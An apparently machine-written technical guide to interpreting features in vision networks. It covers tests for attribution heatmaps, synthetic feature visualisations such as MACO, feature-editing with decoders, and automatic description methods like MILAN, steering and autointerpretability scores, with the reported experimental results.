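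The last ranking puts the face at the bottom even though the feature can't fire without it. The ranking still gets the best possible deletion score, because removing the pills is enough to stop the feature from firing, so only insertion reveals the mistake. If the image had two interchangeable pill bottles and the map missed one, only deletion would show the omission, because inserting the other bottle would restore the whole activation.

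The deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. On ResNet50, HSIC scored better than RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but worse on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours maps that pick out a small region sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they add useful secondary regions earlier.

### What blank and masked inputs do

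All these tests give the network altered images unlike any photograph it was trained on, so the feature may respond to the alteration itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can label an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon. The activation of a balloon feature would then seem to come from the oval's contents rather than its shape.

They reduced the problem by inserting pixels into a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, so that the inserted regions had no sharp edges. For deletion they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The blurred canvas raised every method's insertion score. They reported 0.727 for RISE on ResNet50, compared with 0.554 in Novello and colleagues' experiments. The networks and settings may have differed in other ways too, so scores from different papers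 aren't directly comparable.

A blank image can also activate a feature. If a feature responds to night skies, covering part of a beach scene with black may raise its value, and occlusion will make it look as if the beach was suppressing the feature. The auditor should record the feature's value on a blank image before using that image as a canvas.

The colour of the hidden regions also depends on whether the image is masked before or after preprocessing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that masking after preprocessing fills the hidden regions with whatever colour preprocessing maps to zero. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, the hidden regions are that average colour instead of black. Repeating the test with a second fill, such as a blur, is a quick way to check whether the conclusion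 depends on the fill.

### Randomised weights and second opinions

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. For example, an edge detector would outline the bird in every photograph, and people might mistake the outline for an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and making the map again. The test can randomize the layers cumulatively, from the output down until all are random, or randomize a single layer while the others keep their learned weights. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned.

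*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular gradient methods known for crisp pictures, fail one test. It also describes a second test, which compares a method's map with the map it produces for a network trained on shuffled labels.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A map could highlight the wrong patch in the trained model and still change completely when the weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers more than this when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. A dictionary feature may also never fire once the layers beneath it are random. In that case, the auditor can explain the feature's value before the ReLU or TopK step, which is rarely exactly zero.

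Comparing two methods checks location more directly. Colin and colleagues took the brightest point of each HSIC map and scored it on the RISE map for the same feature and image, on a scale where 0.5 is the map's average value and 1 its maximum. The median scores for the six networks were between 0.889 and 0.949, so the methods nearly always agreed on a strong region. But both methods hide random squares of the image, so the masking could cause the same error in both. Agreement between RISE and AttnLRP would be better evidence because AttnLRP never alters the image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control for methods that read a network's internals.

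### What a correct map leaves open

Even if the map for Despair passes every test and highlights both the pills and the face, it doesn't show whether the feature needs both or whether either is enough on its own. Measuring the feature's activation on four images would settle this: one with both, one with only the pills, one with only the face, and one with neither.

As with the striped wing, the map doesn't show which property activates the feature. The pills are small, round, white and scattered, and the feature might respond to any of these.

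### When the plain activation map is enough

In a convolutional layer with a small receptive field, the pixels that cause an activation must be close to it, so the plain map is usually good enough. The map is also a reasonable starting point for patch-token features in the early layers of a transformer, where Han and colleagues found that almost all features were local. Most of the features they inspected in later layers were local too. An auditor can quickly check a particular feature by pasting the patches that are brightest on the map into a blurred copy of the photograph and running the network on the result. If the feature recovers most of its original value, and the blurred copy alone does not activate it, those patches are enough to activate the feature.

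Attribution is needed if that check fails, if the bright patches are scattered or lie on background, or if the feature fires on the [CLS] token or a register. It is also worth the effort whenever a description will support a serious claim, such as that a medical model relies on a ruler next to a mole. For a transformer, AttnLRP is the practical method to run first, followed by RISE or HSIC on the few features that will be named in the report. If the two maps disagree, the auditor can cover each candidate region in turn and see which one stops the feature from firing.

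## What to show the auditor: example images, synthetic images and edited images

Once a heatmap has located the region that activates a feature, the auditor uses other images to find out which property of that region is responsible. These can be photographs from a dataset, synthetic images optimised to activate the feature, or copies of a photograph with the feature turned up or down. In experiments, photographs helped people at least as much as synthetic images did.

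### Top images, low images and the middle of the range

Top images are easy to get, because one run over a dataset gives every feature's value on every photograph, and the auditor only has to sort the results. But nine top images cover very little of what a feature responds to. If a feature fires on 1% of 50,000 photographs, those nine are among 500 photographs that activate it.

This matters most for polysemantic features. Suppose a feature's activation reaches 10 on cat faces and 7 on car fronts. With enough cats in the dataset, all nine top images will show cats, and the auditor will describe the feature as a cat detector. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the same criticism of synthetic images, which also show only what activates a feature most strongly and can miss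 a property that produces 70% of the maximum activation.

Photographs from the middle of the activation range can reveal the feature's second meaning. The auditor divides the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width, perhaps four, and draws a few photographs at random from each. In the example, cars would appear in the band from 5 to 7.5. Bands of equal width work better than groups with equal numbers of photographs, because most activations are usually weak and equal groups would mostly show photographs that barely activate the feature. Borowski and colleagues did not test mid-range samples, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than measured gains.

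Low-activation images show what a feature does not respond to. For example, if a plain gull gives the stripe feature a value of zero, the auditor can rule out "wings" as its description. In a forced-choice test by Borowski and colleagues, people were 73% accurate with one top photograph and 91% accurate with nine top and nine low photographs. Some of that gain came from the extra top images, but adding low images also helped on its own, and three participants said the low images were important to their decisions.

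A dictionary feature is exactly zero on most photographs, so the "nine lowest" images are an arbitrary pick from thousands of ties. Unrelated images, such as a truck or a pizza, rule out very few explanations of what the feature detects. Near misses are more useful, and the auditor can find them by using another network to rank the zero-valued photographs by their similarity to the top images. For a stripe feature, this might produce woodpeckers with plain backs.

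### Synthetic images

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic objective and the update rule that pursues it. With $z(x)$ for the feature's value on image $x$, they are

$$x^* = \arg\max_x z(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial x}$$

A synthetic image usually starts as random noise. At each step, the gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise the feature's value, and the step size η sets the size of the change. This process finds a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different pictures, and an auditor should make several.

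Synthetic images can separate things that always occur together in photographs. Dog eyes appear with dog faces, so the same photographs may most strongly activate both an eye feature and a face feature. A synthetic image only has to contain what raises the feature's activation, so one made for the eye feature should show eyes without faces.

Without further constraints, however, the result usually looks like noise. Suppose a tiny change to each of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values raises the feature's value by 0.0001. Nobody would notice the changes, but together they raise the value by about 15. To avoid this kind of result, researchers subtract a penalty for unrealistic images:

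$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; z(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The regulariser $R$ might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in a noisy image. Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at every step, so only patterns that survive these changes can keep the activation high. A third restricts the search to images that a generative model can produce.

The method used to make a synthetic image affects what the auditor sees. Penalising fine detail removes genuine edges as well as noise. A generative model makes realistic pictures, but if a picture has whiskers, the auditor can't tell whether the feature responds to whiskers or the generative model added them because it usually draws cats with whiskers.

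The most widely used method, published by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in 2017, describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and boosts the coarse ones. It also needs about a dozen kinds of random transformation. This worked on older networks such as VGG. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that, on a vision transformer, the method produced images that were very hard to interpret because they had far more fine detail than photographs have.

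### MACO: keeping the strengths of the waves fixed

MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The phases carry most of what people use to recognise objects. For example, the waves $\sin x$, $\sin(3x)/3$ and $\sin(5x)/5$ all rise through zero at the same point, so their sum has a sharp edge there. If the waves shift relative to one another, the edge breaks up into bumps, even though each wave is as strong as before.

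MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ z\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image to waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts it back, $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and τ is a random transformation. The image can't fill up with fine noise because the fine waves are never stronger than in an average photograph. Fixing the magnitudes also removes the need for λ, halves the number of values to optimise, and cuts the transformations to two, random crops and added noise. MACO also averages the gradients from all the steps to find the areas that the optimisation changed most, and makes the rest of the image transparent.

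Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures had recognisable content by making images for 500 ImageNet classes and running six other classifiers on them. For images made from a ResNet, the other classifiers identified the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases with MACO and 20% to 64% with the 2017 method. For images made from a vision transformer, they identified it in 48% to 84% of cases with MACO and 25% to 62% with the 2017 method.

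More natural pictures activate the target less strongly. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average class score was 5.05 with both crops and noise, 8.18 without the crops, and 11.7 without either. The images looked less like photographs as each transformation was removed. A MACO image therefore shows an auditor a compromise between what the feature responds to most and what looks natural.

The fixed magnitudes also rule out some images. MACO can draw a patch of stripes, but not regular stripes across the whole image, because those concentrate their strength in a few waves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some things about a network, including its reliance on irrelevant cues.

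MACO images can still repeat the same motif many times. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by collecting photographs that activate the feature, then optimising an image so that its values in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the photographs, rather than maximising the activation. Suppose an eye channel has values of 0, 0, 0 and 5 at four positions in a typical photograph, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 in an image covered in eyes. The mean squared difference between the sorted lists is (25 + 25 + 25 + 0) ÷ 4 = 18.75. An image with one eye could have a difference of 0, so the method favours it.

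Photographs of birds' beaks often contain grass, so a synthetic image that matched them on every channel would contain grass too. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to weight the channels by their relevance to the feature. They report that people found the resulting images easier to understand. However, if the reference photographs don't cover one of the feature's meanings, the synthetic image probably won't either.

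### Activation grids and atlases

A synthetic image can also represent a whole activation vector if the optimisation pushes the activations towards that vector's direction instead of raising one feature. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this to make an activation grid, with a small synthetic image for every position in a photograph. For a bird, the squares over the head might show eyes and beaks, and those over the wing might show feathers. The auditor can see roughly what the layer represents across the photograph without first choosing a feature.

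An activation atlas does this for a whole dataset. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the procedure for a million images:

1. Record the activation vector at one random position in each image.
2. Place the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are close together.
3. Divide the map into cells and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a synthetic image for each average and display it in its cell.

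The atlas is good for finding things to investigate, such as an unexpected group of images near those for a class. But it can mislead about any single vector. If a cell contains the vectors (1, 0) for fur and (0, 1) for wheels, their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the picture made from that average may show a furry wheel that appears in no photograph. A flat map also can't preserve all the distances between vectors of several hundred numbers, so some neighbours on the map are not very similar. Putting a few of the original image patches beside each cell lets the auditor check for both problems.

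### Are photographs or synthetic images more helpful?

Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 with the 2017 method. Participants took the forced-choice test with nine top and nine low reference images, either all photographs or all synthetic. The two test images were always photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, which made the task about as easy as possible.

In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to chance with no reference images. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident in their correct answers. The gap in accuracy was wider in the second experiment, where 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. With a single reference image, they scored 73% and 64%.

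The advantage held across most layers. Experts did no better than people with no background in the subject. Accuracy was slightly higher on channels chosen for their clear synthetic images than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the synthetic images did badly because the tested channels were unusually confusing.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that auditors mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, so this is the right test. That is reasonable, but people could still choose the right image by recognizing its category, a shortcut that Colin and colleagues later tried to remove by matching categories. Synthetic images often reveal less about the category, so the ten-point gap may overstate how much better people understand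 the channel from photographs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The strongest claim for synthetic images is that they show what causes an activation, whereas photographs also include things that merely occur alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced a channel's activation the most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

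This prevents the shortcut, because both copies show the same scene. Someone who knows only that the channel responds to pictures of dogs can't use that to choose between a dog with its head covered and a dog with its legs covered.

The researchers ran the test on channels from nine layers of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image. The two lead researchers also took the test.

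| Reference images | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image, including blurred photographs that highlight the most important patch, raised online participants' accuracy by only six or seven percentage points. Simple rules that used no reference images were nearly as accurate as the participants who saw them. Choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast.

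These results are consistent with the much higher scores in the earlier test. Reference images help people recognise the kind of picture a channel responds to, but help much less with identifying which part of the picture triggers the response. An auditor who can easily pick out new examples should therefore still be cautious about naming a cause.

The size of the square may also have limited the scores. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, it covers about 16% of the image, which is too much to separate an eye from the fur around it. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies produced very different activations. The average of 67% includes some channels that people could predict well and others where they were close to guessing.

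### Does MACO do better?

Fel and colleagues tested MACO in a similar way, with 174 people after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw either images from the 2017 method, MACO images with transparency, MACO images without it, or no reference images. They answered 57 questions, on 19 ImageNet classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

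The researchers had to change how they placed the squares. In a pilot with the original placement, people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. In the main study, that square covered another object or a different part of the same object.

Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from showing no reference images. Compared with showing none, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without transparency and 2.0 with it. For example, someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 79% of the time without transparency and 75% with it. The two versions did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that transparency helped. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks.

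This is good evidence that MACO improves on the 2017 method for output classes, but weaker evidence that it does so for the features an auditor usually inspects. All 19 targets were named classes, such as broccoli and cowboy boot. A participant who recognised broccoli in the synthetic image could choose the copy with the broccoli uncovered. Many features inside a network have no name like this. The study also didn't test photographs, so it can't show whether MACO images are more useful than top images.

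### Networks process synthetic images differently

A synthetic image might activate a feature through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by comparing the activations from both kinds of image layer by layer. If a picture optimised for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same channels in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The similarity between the activations from two cat photographs is a reasonable upper limit for this overlap.

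Suppose four channels respond to fur, ears, whiskers and fine noise. Two photographs of cats might produce activations of (5, 4, 3, 0) and (4, 5, 3, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A synthetic image with activations of (1, 0, 9, 12) has a similarity of only 0.30 to the first photograph, even if it produces a higher cat score.

Geirhos and colleagues find that standard networks process synthetic and natural images largely along different paths. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, though they still consider it a useful tool. They also prove that it can be guaranteed to be reliable only for networks we already know a lot about. Someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

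An auditor can repeat the comparison for a single feature by running its synthetic image and its top images through the network. If their activations in earlier layers share little, the synthetic image may suggest ideas to test on photographs, but it shouldn't count as evidence for a description. VITAL's objective is an improvement in this respect because it matches values in earlier layers to those of photographs.

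### Changing a feature and decoding the result

Neither top images nor heatmaps can separate two features that fire on the same patches. One feature might respond to the presence of spots on a bird and another to how dense the spots are, with nearly the same top images for both. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, developed RecSAEI, which changes one feature inside the network and turns the result back into a picture. It works on dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder trained on patch tokens:

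1. Run a photograph through the network as far as the last layer's input, and compute the feature's value at every patch.
2. Select the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four.
3. Scale the feature's value at those patches.
4. Run the last layer, then use a separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from patch tokens, to produce a picture.
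5. Compare the pictures with the feature reduced and increased.

For patch $p$ with token $h_p$, feature value $z_{p,k}$ and dictionary direction $w_k$, the edited token is

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

A γ of 0 removes the feature, a γ of 1 leaves it unchanged and a γ of 2 doubles it. For example, if the token is (1.3, 1.6, 0.2) and a stripes feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a value of 2, removing the feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.1, 0, 0.2). Doubling the feature instead gives (2.5, 3.2, 0.2).

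The formula keeps the part of the token that the sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. If Gu and colleagues had decoded the autoencoder's reconstruction instead, the autoencoder's errors would have appeared in the picture along with the edit. The image decoder also adds errors, so an auditor should compare the edited pictures with a picture decoded from the unedited tokens rather than with the original photograph.

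In one example, the images with high and low activations suggested that a feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature represented the tail's colour.

### From a [CLS] feature back to patches

A feature of the [CLS] token is harder to edit because the decoder accepts only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore find patch features that influence the [CLS] feature and change those instead. They compute the gradient $g_p$ of the [CLS] feature's value with respect to each patch token, and keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length. Each patch feature $k$ then gets a score:

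$$q_{p,k} = g_p \cdot w_k, \qquad \sigma_k = \sum_p \lvert z_{p,k}\, q_{p,k} \rvert$$

The sensitivity $q$ measures how much the [CLS] feature would change if the patch moved slightly along the patch feature's direction. Multiplying it by $z$ gives gradient times input for the patch feature, so a feature absent from a patch adds nothing there, however high its sensitivity. Gu and colleagues ranked features by sensitivity alone and kept 128, of which 96% were inactive in all the selected patches.

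They keep the $K$ highest-scoring features and combine their directions, weighted by sensitivity, into one direction $u_p$ for each patch:

$$u_p \propto \sum_{k} q_{p,k}\, w_k, \qquad h'_p = h_p + s\,\lVert H \rVert\, u_p$$

Here $\lVert H \rVert$ is the overall size of all the patch tokens and $s$ is the strength of the edit. A negative $s$ reduces the [CLS] feature.

Following the raw gradient would be simpler, but the pictures degrade. At a strength of 0.03, it raised the [CLS] feature by 342.5 inside the network. When the edited picture was decoded and run through the network again, the feature was 18.5 lower than it had been without the edit. Using 256 patch features instead gave a smaller increase inside the network (99.8), but an increase of 33.9 remained after decoding, so more of the change was present in the picture an auditor would see.

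The list of patch features is also useful evidence. For one [CLS] feature, the highest-scoring patch features included some for colour and shape. The top one fired mainly on the background, and Gu and colleagues interpret it as a signal that an object is present elsewhere in the image. An auditor who saw only the bird's neck change colour would miss that contribution.

### How much do edited images help?

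To compare types of evidence, Gu and colleagues used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, with five pairs of test images per feature. The images in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's value. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, was given some evidence about the feature and, in place of a human judge, had to pick the image with the higher value. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs, and SigLIP 2 is a newer version of SigLIP.

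| Dataset and network | Written description | Top images | Top and edited | Top and low | Top, low and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
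| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Adding low images to the top images helped most, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding edited images as well raised it by at most another 1.8 points, and in one of the eight settings, ImageNet with DINOv3, lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2%. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the ImageNet changes could be due to chance. The gains on birds and cars are more convincing because they appear in all six of their settings.

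Low-activation images also take much less computation than edited images, since they need no decoder. They helped people in experiments by Borowski and colleagues, whereas the evidence for edited images comes only from a language model. People might notice changes that the model doesn't detect, or read too much into changes that don't affect its output.

How the active region was marked also affected the score. In a smaller test with 200 features, the judge scored 70.6% when the top images had a coloured overlay and 67.0% when they had outlines around the active patches.

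### When an edit doesn't do what it should

An edited picture is useful only if the intended feature changed. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the decoded pictures through the network again. When they edited a single patch feature, its value moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Edits to [CLS] features, which combine many patch features, succeeded 87.0% of the time.

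In more than a third of the edits to patch features, the picture shows a change other than the intended one. An auditor should measure the feature again in every decoded picture and discard the pictures where the edit failed. Repeating the edit on several photographs is another useful check. When Gu and colleagues increased one [CLS] feature in different photographs of cars, the headlights generally became taller and brighter.

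Even a successful edit depends on the decoder, which learned what images usually look like. If white tails usually come with white wing bars in its training data, the decoder may add the bars when the auditor increases a feature for white tails. Generative models cause the same problem in feature visualisation. The auditor can check whether a white tail alone activates the feature by painting only the tail white in an ordinary photograph and measuring the feature.

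## Writing and checking a description of what the feature depicts

A description is a claim about which images will activate a feature and which will not. The main decision in writing one is how specific to make it.

### How specific a description should be

Suppose a feature's top images all show stingrays from above, and the heatmaps cover the eyes, which bulge from the top of the body. The descriptions "stingray", "the stingray's bulging eyes" and "bulging eyes" all fit this evidence, but they lead to different predictions about which other photographs will activate the feature.

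| New photograph | "Stingray" | "The stingray's bulging eyes" | "Bulging eyes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another stingray from above | fires | fires | fires |
| The underside of a stingray, where no eyes are visible | fires | silent | silent |
| A frog | silent | silent | fires |

If the feature fires on the frog but not on the underside of the stingray, "bulging eyes" is the best of the three descriptions. A description that is too broad covers images on which the feature does not fire, and one that is too narrow misses images on which it does. An auditor can start with the narrowest description that fits all the top images and test each detail in turn. The auditor should drop "stingray" if the feature still fires on a different animal, but keep "eyes" if painting over the eyes stops the feature from firing.

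Some descriptions also need to mention context outside the highlighted region. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the automatic describer MILAN, gives the example of a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The activation map highlights the grass, so "grass" can seem like a complete description until the auditor tests an image of grass without animals and the neuron doesn't fire.

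### The early describers: MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

At five minutes per feature, a person would need 640 hours to describe a dictionary of 7,680 entries. Network Dissection automated the job in 2017, but it could only choose labels from a fixed list. MILAN was an early attempt to write free text instead. It works in four steps:

1. Take the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and keep only the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile.
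2. Use a captioning model to propose 50 descriptions, each with a probability $p(d \mid E)$ that a person would write description $d$ for this set of regions $E$.
3. Use a second model to estimate $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write the same words for any neuron at all.
4. Choose the description with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The second term raises the scores of unusual descriptions. Suppose the captioning model gives "grass" a probability of 10% and "grass near animals" 6%, while their probabilities across all neurons are 5% and 0.05%. Their scores are −1.70 and −1.29, so MILAN selects the more specific description, whereas the captioning model alone would have selected "grass".

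Both models were trained on 60,000 descriptions that online workers wrote for about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against human ones on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The captioning model alone scored between 0.27 and 0.34, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25.

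MILAN sometimes made severe mistakes. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and it described a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. Other descriptions were vague or covered the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's dependence on a special set of human descriptions limits its use on other material. *DeViL* (2023), a later describer trained on the same descriptions, raised the average BERTScore only from 0.362 to 0.382.

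CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, describes neurons without needing labelled images. The auditor supplies a list of words, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each word. The method then gives the neuron the word whose scores across the images most closely follow its activations. For example, if a neuron fires on a zebra and a striped shirt but not on a gull, "stripes" will fit better than "animal". As Chiaburu and colleagues note, the auditor has to specify the set of concepts, so CLIP-Dissect can't return "bulging eyes" if it isn't on the list.

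### Multimodal models that read highlighted regions

Newer methods give the evidence to a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a 72-billion-parameter model to describe features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a smaller model that answers questions about images. Their SAE had 131,072 features and was placed in the part of LLaVA-NeXT-8B that processes image and text tokens together, so these features are further from the pixels than those of a vision encoder.

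For each feature, the researchers found the five images, out of 46,684, with the highest average activation, blacked out everything except the most active patches, and asked the larger model what the visible regions had in common. The model could also reply that it could not explain the feature, which is useful because many features have no clear theme.

To check a description, Zhang and colleagues shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks", had a segmentation model outline whatever matched the phrase, and compared the outline with the feature's active region. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, averaged 0.20 across a subset of 5,000 features, against 0.005 for random images. It averaged 0.39 for materials but only 0.10 for colours, perhaps because segmentation models are better at outlining objects and surfaces. The researchers used the same five images to write and check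 each description, so the scores don't measure how well the descriptions apply to new images.

Judges also assessed whether descriptions matched the highlighted regions. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, approved 89% of 600 cases. Human experts made 120 judgments of 60 descriptions and approved 75%. The samples differed in size, but the gap suggests that a language model is more lenient than a person.

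### Description by steering

When a top image shows a bird on a branch, a describer may well mention the bird even if the feature responds to the branch. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by removing the photographs. Their method needs a vision encoder that already feeds a language model:

1. Give the combined model a plain white image.
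2. At a chosen layer of the vision encoder, add the feature's direction $w_k$ to every token, $h'_p = h_p + \alpha w_k$, where α sets the strength.
3. Ask the language model what it sees.

The effect of such a change in an image generator is visible in the generated picture, as Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) showed in *One-Step is Enough*. A vision encoder produces no picture, so the language model has to describe the effect in words.

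For one feature, the description from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms," while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the language model was not just generating plausible text. Descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

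Ferrando and colleagues tested descriptions by using an image generator to make images from them. They measured how often a generated image activated the feature more than a random photograph did, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares steering, top images with heatmaps, and a hybrid that steers the encoder while it processes the top images.

| Method | Gemma 3 encoder | InternVL3 encoder |
|---|---|---|
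| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst, although it did as well as top images on the test comparing segmented regions with active regions. One reason may be that the drawing test doesn't penalize a description for emphasizing the wrong object. A picture drawn from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so it activates the branch feature even though the description emphasizes the bird.

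To count such mistakes, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most in region overlap. For 125 of these features in the Gemma 3 encoder, steering produced a description of the background, but top images with heatmaps produced a description of an animal. (The paper gives this share as 47.7%, but it is 41.7%.) The number fell to 23 when the top images showed only the active patches. Blacking out inactive patches is an easy precaution, but if a feature responds to grass near animals, it would also hide the animals. These cases are mistakes only if the steering descriptions are correct, and the features were chosen for disagreement, so the counts don't give the error rate for ordinary features.

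Steering is also useful for checking descriptions written from top images. These descriptions scored higher when they were closer in meaning to the steering description of the same feature, so an auditor with thousands of features could inspect the ones where the two disagree. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of three descriptions for each feature, but only about 5,000 of 7,690 passed their quality thresholds.

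Testing a description by generating images from it has also worked on animal brains. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro described neurons in the visual cortex of macaques from the 15 images that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Images generated from the descriptions drove over 96% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4, a later visual area, but only 56% in V1, which responds to simple edges. The researchers suggest that everyday language may lack words for such simple patterns. An auditor describing an early-layer feature may do better with a measurement, such as "a dark-to-light edge at 30 degrees".

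### Checking a description by predicting activations

A good description should let someone who has never seen the feature predict its activations. Researchers first used this idea to score explanations of language models, with one language model writing the explanation and another predicting the activations from it. The result is called the Autointerpretability Score (AIS). Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026:

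1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Take ten images that activate a feature strongly. Give a language model the captions and activations for the 80 squares of five of them, and ask what concept the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model that concept and the captions for 160 new squares, from the other five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict each square's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
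5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

One feature, described as responding to green vegetation, had true activations of 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 and 5 on the first six squares. The language model predicted 9, 8, 4, 9, 9 and 5. The correlation was 0.73 for these six squares and 0.76 for all 160. Four of these six predictions were far too high, but correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

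The average AIS per SAE ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues scored only the 200 features with the highest average activation among those that fired often enough, so we can infer little about rare features from these averages.

To check that the language model was using the captions, they also shuffled them randomly on one SAE. The average AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score doesn't come merely from guessing typical activation levels. This doesn't show that the descriptions are specific enough, because half the test images are random and a broad description may be enough to tell them from the top images.

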